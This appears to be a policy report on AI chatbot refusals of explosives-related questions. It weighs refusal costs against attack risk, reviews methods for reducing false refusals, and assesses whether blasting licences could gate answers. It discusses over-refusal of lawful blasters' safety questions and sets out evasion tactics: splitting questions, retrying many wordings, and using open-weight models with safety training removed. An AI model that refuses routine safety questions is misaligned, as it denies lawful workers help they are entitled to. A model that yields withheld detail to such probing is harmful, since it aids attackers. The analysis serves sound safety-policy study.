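The letters concern guns, but companies could apply most of the same measures to explosives. A blanket block on the subject would affect lawful workers far more than a crisis response that required a sign of violent intent, which would rarely affect them because few blasters express any. A policy published in one place might also help a quarry manager find out whether blasting questions are allowed, which is hard to tell from some companies' current rules.

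The Associated Press, whose story AsiaOne carried, asked the companies for comment but reported no replies, and it quoted no civil-liberties group. Such a group would likely object that more human review means more company staff reading private conversations. This objection would matter especially to blasters, because the ordinary vocabulary of their trade could get their conversations flagged for review.

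OpenAI had already changed its approach to police referrals after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. It had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police, because its reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI would now refer such a case to the police. The case shows the limits of a ban alone, since OpenAI had correctly identified a dangerous user, who then opened a second account.

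### Whether attackers could find the information anyway

The usual argument against refusing is that handbooks and websites already contain the information. Printed guides to making explosives predate chatbots by decades, and a search engine can find technical papers, forum posts and videos in seconds. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a refusal prevents nothing and harms only honest users.

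Some work on terrorism supports this view. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaret and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens more likely ones, such as its use in planning an operation. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* describes Boko Haram's use of AI as a way to improve existing tactics, not a source of new weapons.

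The reply is that finding information is only part of the work. Someone who reads a handbook has to judge whether it is right, understand what it leaves out and connect it with other sources. A chatbot can select, explain and correct information for as long as the person has questions. A former Boko Haram fighter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

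Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that extremists' lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has. If so, patient explanation could be more dangerous than a list of facts. Broekaret and Clarke also accept that small gains in efficiency can add up over time.

Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 harmful prompts to 27 models and judged that about a third of the responses gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search would easily find. The other two-thirds include refusals, so the share was higher among the answers models did give. But these judgements were only about the text. Nobody tested whether people who read the answers could do more than people with a search engine, and that experiment would be hard to run safely for explosives.

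The claim that everything is already public also applies to lawful users. If a search engine is as good as a chatbot, a blaster who gets a refusal loses very little. If the chatbot is valuable because of its explanations, they help the bomb-maker as well as the blaster. But a blaster can ring the supplier or ask a senior colleague, while a lone attacker who asks an expert risks being reported to the police. For formulation questions, a refusal therefore hinders the attacker more than it hinders most lawful users.

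Open-weight models weaken that argument, especially since people have removed the safety training from some of them. Two such models in Tech Against Terrorism's test complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests, and no company can recall a model once people have copied it. A refusal from ChatGPT doesn't stop someone who is running one of these models. Less capable open-weight models may make more mistakes, though, and a beginner may not notice them.

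An attacker can also try another commercial chatbot. Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused requests about explosives around 80% of the time, one of the better results in its test. If three models each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, all three would refuse only about half the time. The actual protection is probably better than that, because models with similar training tend to refuse the same requests.

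A careful company's refusals prevent less harm when its competitors answer the same requests, but they burden its lawful users just as much. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as people interested in committing violence. Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses.

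Refusals therefore probably do the most good against impulsive or inexperienced people acting alone, who may not know where else to look and would gain most from an explanation. They do much less against an organisation with trained staff, several accounts and plenty of time. This is an inference from what each kind of attacker can do, since no one has tracked what people with bad intentions do after a refusal.

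### When refusing is worthwhile

Refusing a class of question is worthwhile when the harm it averts per malicious asker exceeds the total cost to the lawful people who ask the same thing. Let *R* be the number of lawful askers for each malicious one, *C* the cost of a false refusal, and *D* the harm averted per malicious asker. The break-even condition is:

*D* > *R* × *C*

This is the expected harm standard rearranged. *D* is the increase in the chance of an attack (*u*) times the harm the attack would cause (*H*). *R* is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, the number of askers who mean no harm for each one who does. If one asker in 1,001 means harm, *R* is 1,000.

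Nobody has measured *R* or *D*, so every number in the next table is an assumption. An attack costs $50 million, about three and a half times the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. A false refusal costs $7.50 in lost time. For the safety question, it also adds a one-in-a-million risk of death from a missed warning, valued at $14.20.

| | Safety question | Formulation question |
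|---|---|---|
| Lawful askers per malicious one (*R*) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of a false refusal (*C*) | $21.70 | $7.50 |
| Increase in a malicious asker's chance of an attack (*u*) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm averted per malicious asker (*D*) | $50 | $50,000 |
| Cost to lawful askers (*R* × *C*) | $2,170,000 | $7,500 |
| Is refusing worthwhile? | No | Yes |

The answers differ mainly because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how far an audience should stand from a fireworks display, but might gain a lot from knowing how to make an explosive. Lawful askers also outnumber malicious ones by more on questions about storage or first aid, because so many people have an ordinary reason to ask. And refusing a safety question can leave someone in danger.

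Refusing the safety question would still be a mistake if several of the assumptions were badly wrong, because the costs are more than 43,000 times the benefits. Even if an attacker needed a hundred such answers and each contributed as much as the first, the harm averted would be only $5,000. With the original figures, refusing would be worthwhile only if there were fewer than three lawful askers for each malicious one.

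The formulation result is much less secure. It reverses if there are more than about 6,700 lawful askers per malicious one, which is possible if most askers are students or just curious. It also reverses if search engines and open-weight models already provide most of the help. Cutting *u* to 1 in 10,000 would reduce the harm averted to $5,000, less than the $7,500 cost. But if the average attack killed 20 people, the harm would be $284 million, and the harm averted would be $28,400 even at that lower *u*, again more than the cost.

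Under the original assumptions, if people asked a million formulation questions in a year, about 1,000 would come from malicious askers, and refusing them all would prevent about one attack. That estimate is not absurd beside Tech Against Terrorism's 30 or so cases, but those cases accumulated over several years and cover violence in general, not only bombings. If one prevented attack a year seems too high, lowering *u* or raising *R* would reduce the estimate, and either change makes refusing harder to justify.

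AI companies have reasons to refuse more than the condition justifies. The family of a child wounded at Tumbler Ridge is suing OpenAI over the help that ChatGPT allegedly gave the attacker, according to Security Management. A quarry contractor who loses 15 minutes to a refusal is unlikely to sue. An AI company could pay heavily for one harmful answer, while the thousands of lawful users affected by its refusals each lose too little to complain.

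Operating questions fall between the two cases. If an answer about planning a licensed blast raised an attacker's chance of success by 1 in 100,000, refusing it would avert $500 of harm per malicious asker. At $7.50 per false refusal, refusing would be worthwhile only if there were fewer than 67 lawful askers for each malicious one. The ratio of lawful to malicious askers is probably far higher for questions about vibration limits, but it might not be for questions whose answers also reveal how to arrange charges. Restricting the answers to people with a checked licence would raise the ratio, provided that few of the licences were forged or stolen.

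## Reducing false refusals without checking who is asking

Checking a licence takes time, and a volunteer fireworks crew or a one-person quarry contractor may never apply to be verified. It therefore makes sense for AI companies to fix as many false refusals as they can for all users, and to ask for a credential only where a good answer would still be too risky to give an unverified user.

Some false refusals happen because a model reacts to an alarming word, such as "blast", in a harmless question. Others happen even when the model interprets the question correctly, because a full answer would include details that could also help an attacker. Better training can fix the first problem, but a blaster's question would still be about explosive charges.

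### Judging the answer instead of the question

OpenAI introduced a method called safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. Older training rewarded a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse a request. The method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* scores the answer itself. One grader rates its safety, *s*, against the company's policy, and another rates its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is:

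reward = *h* × *s*

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Multiplying the two gives a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 and 1 would get 0.1, and general guidance with a safe alternative that scores 0.6 and 1 would get 0.6, so the model learns to give that kind of guidance. OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score, which now mainly tests whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, not whether the request resembles a request for instructions.

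OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the old one. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, with the rest tied. But when an automated grader scored the safe answers by type of request, helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, where almost any other response is more helpful than a bare refusal, and only slightly on harmless ones.

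The paper's fireworks example shows that the method can even leave a lawful user with less help. OpenAI's earlier model, o3, fully answered a neutrally worded question about firing pyrotechnic effects but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the question was neutral, referring professionals to the manufacturer's data sheet and offering to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. The advice is sound because a data sheet is more reliable than a chatbot's arithmetic, but an operator who wanted the figures got less from the newer model.

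A later method also ties refusal to the content of the answer. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), 43% of ordinary virology questions closely resembled questions about dangerous biology. After standard refusal training, a model was as likely to refuse these virology questions as the dangerous ones. The new method trained the model to answer dangerous questions when a marker was present and refuse them when it was absent. To do both, the model had to represent the answer to each question, and it went back to answering the overlapping virology questions. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, though, so a developer would presumably have to stop users from inserting the marker.

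Neither method overrides a company's policy. If the policy treats any advice about explosive charges as unsafe, a model trained on it will withhold that advice from everyone.

### Partial answers and what they leak

A good partial answer gives the hazards, the rules and the right person to consult, but withholds the hazardous detail. If a user asks about a blast close to the vibration limit, the answer could include advice to check the monitoring records, the instrument's position and the permit's reporting rules. It could also state that it leaves the arrangement of the charges to the blast designer.

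That last statement addresses the complaint that partial answers are vague, since the blaster knows what is missing and whom to ask, but not the risk that a partial answer gives away too much.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version. They sorted the answers to the ambiguous versions by type, and an automated grader judged whether each was safe:

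| Type of answer | Share judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| Direct answer to the request | 52% |
| General answer on the same topic | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer, related task | 19% |

General answers did no better than direct ones because they could still reveal how something worked or where its weak points were. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since models may have given general answers mostly to the riskiest questions. The grader was also unreliable on ambiguous requests. Its harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 between people.

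Even so, the results suggest that it is better to help with a different task than to answer the original question vaguely. For example, a model could help the blaster write a detailed list of questions for the explosives supplier.

Models were also less consistently safe when explaining or troubleshooting than when planning. This matters for chemistry teachers, because "What could go wrong with this demonstration?" is a troubleshooting question. A list of hazards and precautions should be safe to give for most demonstrations, but an explanation of exactly why a mixture failed to react could show someone how to make it work.

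Responses labeled "partial answers" vary widely. In biology, Weidener and colleagues found that some pointed to harmless related information, while others gave a full laboratory procedure with a disclaimer. Good partial answers may also be rarer when a question includes a picture. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that read images, the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, at an average of only 7.9%. A blaster who sends a photo of a damaged label may therefore still get a plain refusal or an unrestricted answer.

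### Training on harmless questions that look dangerous

Safety training can cause false refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that teaching small models to refuse harmful requests also made them refuse more than 20% of harmless ones that looked harmful. Partway through training, one model had about a 10% chance of refusing even an ordinary request.

Some false refusals come from training models on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four small models on 256 safety examples mixed with ordinary ones. In one version, each safety example had a stock refusal followed by a reason. In another, they kept only the reason. On one set of harmless questions with alarming words, removing the stock refusal raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 39% to 71%. Naming the specific danger in each reason,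 instead of referring to "such a request", raised it to 80%.

Safety declined slightly. When the team deleted the stock refusals, the share of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 2% to 6% on one of two sets. Resistance to deliberate attempts to evade the safeguards hardly changed.

One of the team's examples is a model that refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon. The wording alone causes that mistake, because nothing in the question is dangerous. Refusing to answer a fireworks operator's question about audience distance would be nearly the same mistake. A quarry blaster's question is different because "blow up" would refer to an actual explosion.

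The training data in *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) come closer to the blaster's problem. One AI model wrote harmless questions that looked dangerous, another tried to judge whether they were harmful, and the team kept only those that at least one model had refused. The example answers describe a safe and an unsafe reading of each question, respond to the safe one in detail and warn about the other.

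Adding about 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones raised Llama 3 8B's rate of useful answers from 57% to 99% on the team's own test, but only from 45% to 65% on *OR-Bench*'s hardest questions, which came from a different source. The *OR-Bench* result is the better guide to how the method would work on unfamiliar questions from a quarry. Scores on four safety tests stayed the same or improved slightly, and the model did not become easier to trick.

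Both rates count a safe partial answer as useful, so they don't measure how many people got everything they needed. Zhang and colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the gain might be smaller in a commercial model that already handles such questions better. The method would still be easy to adapt. Blasters and fireworks operators could supply routine questions, and safety specialists could check the example answers before training.

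### Fixes applied after training

Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tried to reduce false refusals without retraining models. They built the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB), which has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones, and marked the words likely to cause a refusal. A program that estimates how much each word influences the response identified the marked words with 82% accuracy.

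The team then tried three fixes: telling the model to ignore the word, having a model rephrase the question, and reducing the attention that the model paid to the word internally. Every fix made all four Llama models answer more safe prompts, and also more unsafe ones. The table gives the results for two of the models:

| Fix | Llama 2 13B: safe prompts answered | Llama 2 13B: unsafe prompts answered | Llama 3.1 8B: safe prompts answered | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe prompts answered |
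|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 28.5% | 91.6% | 68.5% |
| Ignore the word | 92.1% | 30.5% | 93.0% | 71.0% |
| Rephrase the question | 97.5% | 32.0% | 98.7% | 70.0% |
| Reduce attention to the word | 96.4% | 44.0% | 96.0% | 71.5% |

Rephrasing was the best of the three methods, raising Llama 2 13B's Youden's J from 0.58 to about 0.66. Reducing attention lowered J to 0.52 because it removed more correct refusals than false ones. Llama 3.1 8B had few correct refusals to lose, since it already answered more than two-thirds of the unsafe prompts.

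Both blasters and attackers can rephrase a question by hand. Rephrasing can also change the question's meaning. If "blast" becomes "rock-breaking work", the model may give advice about hydraulic hammers. An automatic rewriter for blasting would have to keep the technical meaning and remove only the wording that sounds threatening by accident, which is hard because "blasting" is itself the name of the job.

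### Passing a blocked question to another model

When a classifier blocks a question to one of Anthropic's strongest models, a less capable model can often answer it instead. In an early version of this fallback, developers had to reroute the questions themselves. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advised them to resend blocked requests to an older model and warned that even harmless strings of computer code could set off the filters.

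Claude's apps now switch models automatically and tell the user. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, blocked biology and chemistry questions go to Opus 5, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. The best measure of the benefit is the onepot chemistry benchmark, where Opus 5 correctly answered most of the biologics questions that Fable 5 had refused.

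Blasters may benefit much less. The categories that Anthropic lists for Fable 5 don't include explosives. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, has a catch-all category for other parts of the usage policy, which could include explosives. If Anthropic recommends no fallback for a category, the refusal stands. Only a classifier's block triggers a fallback, so a blaster gets no second attempt when the model itself declines.

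Falling back to a weaker model works in biology because that model can give an attacker less help than the stronger one. But much of the dangerous information about conventional explosives is decades old, and a weaker model may be able to supply it just as well. Fallback is therefore better suited to blasters' safety questions than to questions about formulation.

Improving the classifier may do more good. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote its list of allowed and forbidden content, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Some of the earlier blocks may have been correct, so false refusals may not have fallen by the same amount. The approach required no proof of identity, and a company could use it for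 explosives by adding audience distances, storage rules and vibration limits to the list of allowed subjects.

### Tools run by an employer or school

An employer can build a tool that answers workers' questions from manuals, permits and product data sheets that the employer has approved. The tool searches these documents for relevant passages and sends them to a language model, along with the question and the employer's standing instructions. The model then writes an answer that cites the passages.

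The employer can supply context that a public chatbot lacks, such as the site's permitted vibration limit, the products in the store, recent blast records and the blast designer's telephone number. A school could supply its risk assessments and list of approved demonstrations. The model would then have to assume much less, and users would not have to explain their job every time.

The closest existing examples are BME's mining model, the Aila lesson planner and the project that extracted facts from Cambodian clearance reports, but none is a chatbot that answers a blaster's or deminer's operating questions from approved manuals. In the Cambodian project, an open-weight model did almost as well as GPT-4o, so a deployer need not depend on a company's online service. A tool running on an organisation's own computers would avoid the AI company's classifiers and account suspensions, though the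 model might still refuse because of its training.

Context from an employer does not guarantee an answer either. The model can't check a standing instruction that all users are licensed, and such claims have had little success elsewhere. The manuals could even make a block more likely, because a blasting manual is full of the words most likely to trigger one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that its classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

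Designers of a tool that searches blasting manuals can show the search results separately from the model's answer, so that a blaster still sees the right page if the model declines. That page is all the blaster needs for many safety questions.

Approved manuals can be out of date, and an old rule may look more trustworthy when a tool quotes it with a page number. Paper manuals go out of date too, and a public chatbot may repeat an old rule without giving a source. An employer's tool can show each document's date and owner, stop using the document after a review date and replace it for every worker at once. But someone has to keep the documents current, and a small firm may have nobody to spare.

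Sole operators, who probably lose the most from refusals, have no employer to build them a tool. An explosives supplier could run one for its customers, or a trade association for its members. A supplier already has the current data sheets and a strong interest in customers following them.

### Harmless answers that add up

An attacker could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts and ask them in separate conversations. None of these methods fully prevents that, because each mostly assesses one question or conversation at a time.

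The danger of combining answers depends on what they contain. Nobody can build a device from audience distances, storage rules and reporting duties, however many they collect. Answers about operating procedures carry more risk, especially if a model withholds a key detail one time and reveals it another. Uppaal and colleagues gave models each ambiguous request in five wordings. In 25% of cases, some wordings got a safe answer and others an unsafe one.

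If a model withheld a dangerous detail 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 wordings would have a 64% chance of getting it at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but persistence clearly helps. A company can look for repeated attempts on one account, but not easily across several accounts or other companies' chatbots. An employer's tool has an advantage here because each question comes from a known employee who could lose their job.

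### Three questions put through the methods

The table applies each method to three familiar questions. The experiments covered other subjects, so the entries are judgements based on how the methods work.

| Method | Safety: how far back must the audience stand? | Operating: what should we review after a blast close to the vibration limit? | Formulation: how do I prepare this demonstration mixture? |
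|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the answer's content | Resolved | Partly resolved, probably without advice on charges | Still refused, perhaps with a safer demonstration |
| Partial answer | Unnecessary | Partly resolved | Hazards and rules only |
| Training on harmless look-alikes | Resolved | Resolved only if the wording caused the refusal | Little change |
| Rephrasing | Resolved | Uncertain, since the subject may disappear with the word | A leak if it worked |
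| Fallback | Resolved if a classifier caused the refusal | Depends on the second model | Should still be refused |
| Employer's or school's tool | Resolved, with the local rule | Mostly resolved if the site's documents cover it | Resolved only if the school has an approved procedure |

A model should answer the safety question without asking for a credential, and a company whose model still refuses should fix the model or its classifier. The teacher's question is best left to the school, which can direct the teacher to a procedure that a qualified person has already checked. The case for requiring a credential is strongest for the operating question, but only for the part about arranging the charges, because the rest is safe to tell a stranger.

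The number of false refusals left for credentials to address depends on the mix of questions. Suppose that 60 of every 100 false refusals concern safety and 40 concern operations, and that these methods fix 90% of the safety refusals and half of the operations refusals. They would fix 74, leaving 6 about safety and 20 about operations. If they fixed only a quarter of the operations refusals, 36 false refusals would remain.

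## What an explosives licence proves about its holder

Even with better training, AI models would still wrongly refuse some questions, mostly operating questions about how to arrange charges. An AI company that wanted to answer these questions only for professionals would need evidence of who the professionals are. Governments already check many people who work with explosives, but they do it to decide who may have the material. Their licences give nobody a right to information, and many are held by a company rather than by the person typing the question.

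### Federal licences and permits in the United States

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issues licences to businesses that make, import or sell explosives, and permits to those that only use them. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Licenses and Permits*, a quarry that regularly buys explosives needs a user permit, which costs $100 and lasts three years. A quarry that buys no more than six times a year, all within its home state, can get a one-year permit for $25.

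The fees are low, but the checks are fairly demanding. According to ATF's *Apply for a License*, everyone with authority over the firm's explosives policy must submit fingerprints and a photograph. ATF runs a background check on them and on every employee who will possess explosives. An investigator then interviews the applicant in person and reviews the storage and record-keeping requirements. The process takes about 90 days.

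In the background check, ATF looks for reasons to disqualify someone. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* bars several groups from possessing explosives, including fugitives, unlawful drug users, people with a dishonourable discharge, and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. A clean result means ATF found no such history, but it doesn't show what the person plans to do. Matthew Livelsberger, the Las Vegas attacker, was a serving soldier and might well have passed.

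The check doesn't test skill either. The federal rules list nine conditions for approval, covering matters such as criminal history, honesty on the form, business premises and suitable storage. Applicants must certify that they understand state and local explosives law, but none of the conditions requires training or an exam. A permit is therefore poor evidence that anyone at a firm knows how to blast, though it is good evidence that the firm has a lawful supply of explosives.

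### Linking an employee to an employer's permit

When an employee passes the check, ATF notifies the employer and sends the employee a letter of clearance, as ATF's *Background checks and clearances* explains. This letter is the closest thing an ordinary blaster has to a personal federal credential, but it doesn't carry over easily to a new job. The Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME), an American trade body, has asked the government to make clearance records transferable between employers.

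ATF's *Federal Explosives License/Permit Search* lets a licensee "or other user" check online whether a firm's permit is valid by entering part of the permit number. The result includes the expiry date, licence name and trade name, according to ATF's *FEL eZ Check Application*, which describes the service as a way for firms to check a customer's permit before shipping explosives. An AI company could also use the service, but the result would not show whether the person using its AI works for the firm.

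Suppose a blasting company has two directors and 18 employees who handle explosives. ATF has checked all 20, but the search result would show only the company's name. A sole operator who trades under their own name is much easier to verify, because the name on the permit should match the one on their driving licence.

The search is offline from Saturday afternoon until Sunday morning, when many fireworks crews are at work. An AI company would do better to check permits when people sign up than when they ask a question.

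Federal law makes it a crime to use false identification to obtain explosives or a permit. That provision would not cover showing the same document to an AI company to get an answer, though other laws on fraud or forgery might.

### State licences and the rules for mines

Many states license individual blasters, and these licences are better evidence of skill. Requirements vary, but blasters typically need supervised experience, must pass an exam and must renew the licence every few years. Some states similarly license the person in charge of a fireworks display. Several states publish lists of licence holders, but there appears to be no national register, so an AI company would have to check licences state by state.

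Mines have further federal rules, and IME's *Federal Regulations* lists separate standards for surface and underground mines, and for coal and other minerals. In metal mines and stone quarries, trained and experienced people must direct the blasting, and trainees must work in their presence, but the federal rules don't grant a licence for that experience. Surface coal mines need a certified blaster who has passed an exam.

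A coal blaster may have a personal certificate, while an equally skilled limestone blaster in a state without licensing can offer only an employer's statement as proof of skill. An AI company that accepted only certificates would exclude the limestone blaster for reasons unrelated to risk.

### Police certificates in Great Britain

In Great Britain, the police decide who may acquire most explosives. Under *The Explosives Regulations 2014*, a chief officer must issue a certificate to an applicant who is a "fit person" to hold one. Avon and Somerset Police's *Licensing of explosives* adds that applicants need a good reason and that the police will visit them. A certificate to acquire explosives without storing them overnight lasts up to five years.

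Good reasons for holding an explosives certificate include re-enacting historical battles and exploring caves, so a holder may be a hobbyist. The police judge the person's character and purpose, not whether they could plan a quarry blast. In quarries, the operator has to appoint competent people to supervise and fire the shots, so evidence of skill comes from the employer.

Storing explosives may require a separate licence. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells people who store more than 2,000 kilograms to apply to HSE, and those who store less to apply to the local authority or the police. A storage licence is mostly evidence about a site, so it would help confirm that a quarry company is real, but not that a particular user works there.

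According to Police Scotland, new British certificates to acquire and keep explosives have come with a transfer document since March 2022. The document lists the United Nations code numbers of the explosives on the certificate and expires when the certificate does. An AI company could compare those codes with the subject of a question before deciding whether to answer it, so that someone with a re-enactor's certificate would not be given advice on quarry blasting.

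The police don't appear to publish a register of certificate holders, probably because a list of places with explosives would help thieves. To check a certificate, an outsider would need the police to cooperate or have to rely on a scan of it.

### Controls on precursor chemicals

A precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that someone could also turn into an explosive. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bars members of the public from acquiring, possessing or using the most tightly controlled ones. Member states may give individuals a licence for some of these chemicals, valid for up to three years. Professional users don't need this licence, but they must have a demonstrable need connected with their work.

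The seller does much of the checking. A business customer fills in a form, annexed to *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148*, stating what the chemical is for. According to a European Parliament summary, sellers may refuse a suspicious transaction and must report it within 24 hours.

The regulation also applies in Northern Ireland. In Great Britain, individuals need a Home Office licence for the most tightly controlled precursors. Hall (2025), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, notes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* that sellers there have had new duties since the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing.

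These documents would be little help to most people in the five occupations. Blasters and display crews mainly buy finished products, so they seldom need precursors. A school might have a customer's statement, but it would show only that a seller accepted the school's account of one purchase. An outsider could not confirm the statement on a public website, and it would be risky to treat permission to buy one chemical as a reason to answer formulation questions.

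### Competence levels for munitions disposal

The International Mine Action Standards, which the United Nations maintains, define levels of competence for disposing of munitions. People at level 1 deal with single items of types they have trained on. Level 2 adds tasks such as moving munitions and destroying several at once, and level 3 covers a wider range of munitions and more difficult procedures. Level 3+ is for specialists in subjects such as improvised bombs.

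Unlike an ATF permit, a qualification at one of these levels belongs to a person and is evidence of training. The levels measure only skill, so an AI company would need a separate check for a criminal record. How long a qualification stays current depends on national rules and the employer's refresher training.

The main difficulty is verifying a deminer's certificate. The training provider or employer normally issues it, and there appears to be no public international register. A national mine action authority may keep records, but in a country at war or short of money they may be incomplete, and the authority may have nobody free to answer an AI company's queries. For staff of a large charity such as HALO Trust, it would be more practical to ask the employer. A deminer in a small local organisation may have the same training but no comparable way to prove it.

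Police and military technicians usually have stronger backing, because a government employs them and has vetted them. Their service records aren't public, so here too the employer would have to confirm their role.

### The law on explosives and the law on information

Receiving explosives without a licence or permit is generally a federal crime in the United States, even if the recipient's plans are harmless. The law treats information about explosives differently. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, bomb-making instructions appeared on the internet within hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*. Congress eventually responded with 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which restricts teaching or sharing information about making or using explosives only when the person doing so intends a federal crime of violence or knows that one is planned.

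Knowingly helping a bomber is a crime whether or not the helper holds an explosives licence, while a chemist may publish a textbook on explosives without one. If a user described a planned attack to an AI model and then uploaded a valid permit, the permit therefore wouldn't make an unlawful answer lawful for the AI company. It is unclear whether a company "knows" about a plan that only its model has processed.

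British law can also punish the person who receives the information. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect or possess material likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the reader was planning an attack. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the Act lists journalism and academic research as examples without limiting the defence to them.

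A credential could therefore help a British user in a way it would not help an American one. If the police found detailed answers about explosives in a quarry blaster's chat history, a certificate and a job contract would help explain them. A trainee would have less to show, perhaps only an enrolment letter.

The European Union's approach to information is closer to the American one. Its 2017 directive on combating terrorism requires member states to criminalise teaching someone to make or use explosives for terrorism, when the teacher knows the learner intends to use the skills that way. Each country writes its own offence, so the details vary. The separate precursor regulation mainly controls the sale and possession of chemicals.

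None of these laws requires an AI company to check licences before answering a question. A company that did so would be using the licence as a rough guide to how likely the user is to cause harm, a purpose its issuer never intended.

### How much a licence changes the odds

An explosives licence can be useful evidence about its holder's intentions if lawful users are much more likely than dangerous ones to have one, even though it can't prove that those intentions are good.

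All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that for every malicious person who asks a question about arranging charges, 50 lawful people ask it too. Under the earlier assumptions for operating questions, refusing is worthwhile when there are fewer than 67 lawful askers for each malicious one, so a company should refuse. Now suppose that 60% of the lawful askers can prove they hold a licence, but only 1% of the malicious ones can.

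| Group | Lawful askers per malicious one | Should the company answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before any check | 50 | No |
| People with a verified licence | 3,000 | Yes |
| People without one | About 20 | No |

The ratio of lawful to unlawful askers is 50 × 0.60 ÷ 0.01, or 3,000, among licence holders, and 50 × 0.40 ÷ 0.99, or about 20, among everyone else. The licence greatly helps those who have one, but it also makes the remaining users look more suspicious than before. In this example, the 40% of lawful askers without a licence would still get no answer, and a company that watched the figures might become stricter with them.

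The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of malicious askers could show a licence. If the check were easy to fool and 30% could, the ratio among licence holders would be only 100, barely above the break-even point.

### Lawful users without a suitable credential

Some people who need operating answers can't get a federal clearance. ATF won't add people to a firm's list if they don't work for the firm or never possess explosives. An engineer who plans blasts from an office may therefore have no clearance, despite asking more sensitive questions than the colleague who drives the delivery truck. IME wants ATF to let companies put subcontractors, temporary workers and interns through the same check. As a trade body, IME has an interest in easier hiring, but its request also shows which workers the current system leaves out.

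Other people are exempt because the government trusts their employer. eCFR's *Exemptions* exempts deliveries of explosives to federal, state and local agencies, so a police bomb squad doesn't need an ATF permit to receive them. It also exempts consumer fireworks and laboratory chemicals that don't require an explosives warning label. Most school chemistry falls into that last group, so a typical chemistry teacher has no explosives credential. Many American states let anyone look up a teaching certificate online, but it shows only that the person may teach.

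ATF (2011) explained in an industry newsletter that public colleges and universities are generally exempt from licensing, while private ones need a licence or permit to acquire explosives. Two researchers doing the same experiment could therefore have different paperwork because one works at a state university. A theorist who models explosions on a computer may have no paperwork at either kind of institution.

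Students aren't employees, so they can't appear on a private college's list of cleared employees. They may handle explosives only under the direct supervision of someone authorised to handle them. An AI company could copy that arrangement by letting a supervisor share an answer with a class instead of giving each student separate access.

Trainee blasters are in a similar position. They may have passed ATF's background check but not yet a state exam, and they have more to learn than anyone else on the site. Answering their safety questions requires no credential and would cover part of what they need. An AI model can reasonably refer them to their supervising blaster for advice on arranging charges.

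### Matching credentials to questions

No single credential described here proves a person's identity, criminal record, skill and current job all at once. A state blaster's licence and an employer's federal permit together come close if the employer confirms that the person still works there. The table assumes that an AI company has verified each credential and that everyone already gets answers to safety questions. The last column is a judgement, since no regulator has set a standard for it.

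| Occupation | Credential | What it proves | Questions it could reasonably unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine and quarry blasters | State licence or coal-mine certificate, plus the employer's federal permit | The person has met a standard of skill, and the firm has a lawful supply | Operating questions, including the arrangement of charges |
| Blasters in states without licensing | Letter of clearance, plus the employer's confirmation of role and training | ATF found no disqualifying record, and the employer vouches for the person's skill | Operating questions |
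| Demolition crews | The same as for blasters | The same, though a quarry licence may not show experience with buildings | Operating questions within the person's experience |
| Fireworks and stage-effects operators | State operator's licence, plus the display company's federal permit | The person may run a display, and the company may receive display fireworks | Operating questions about finished fireworks |
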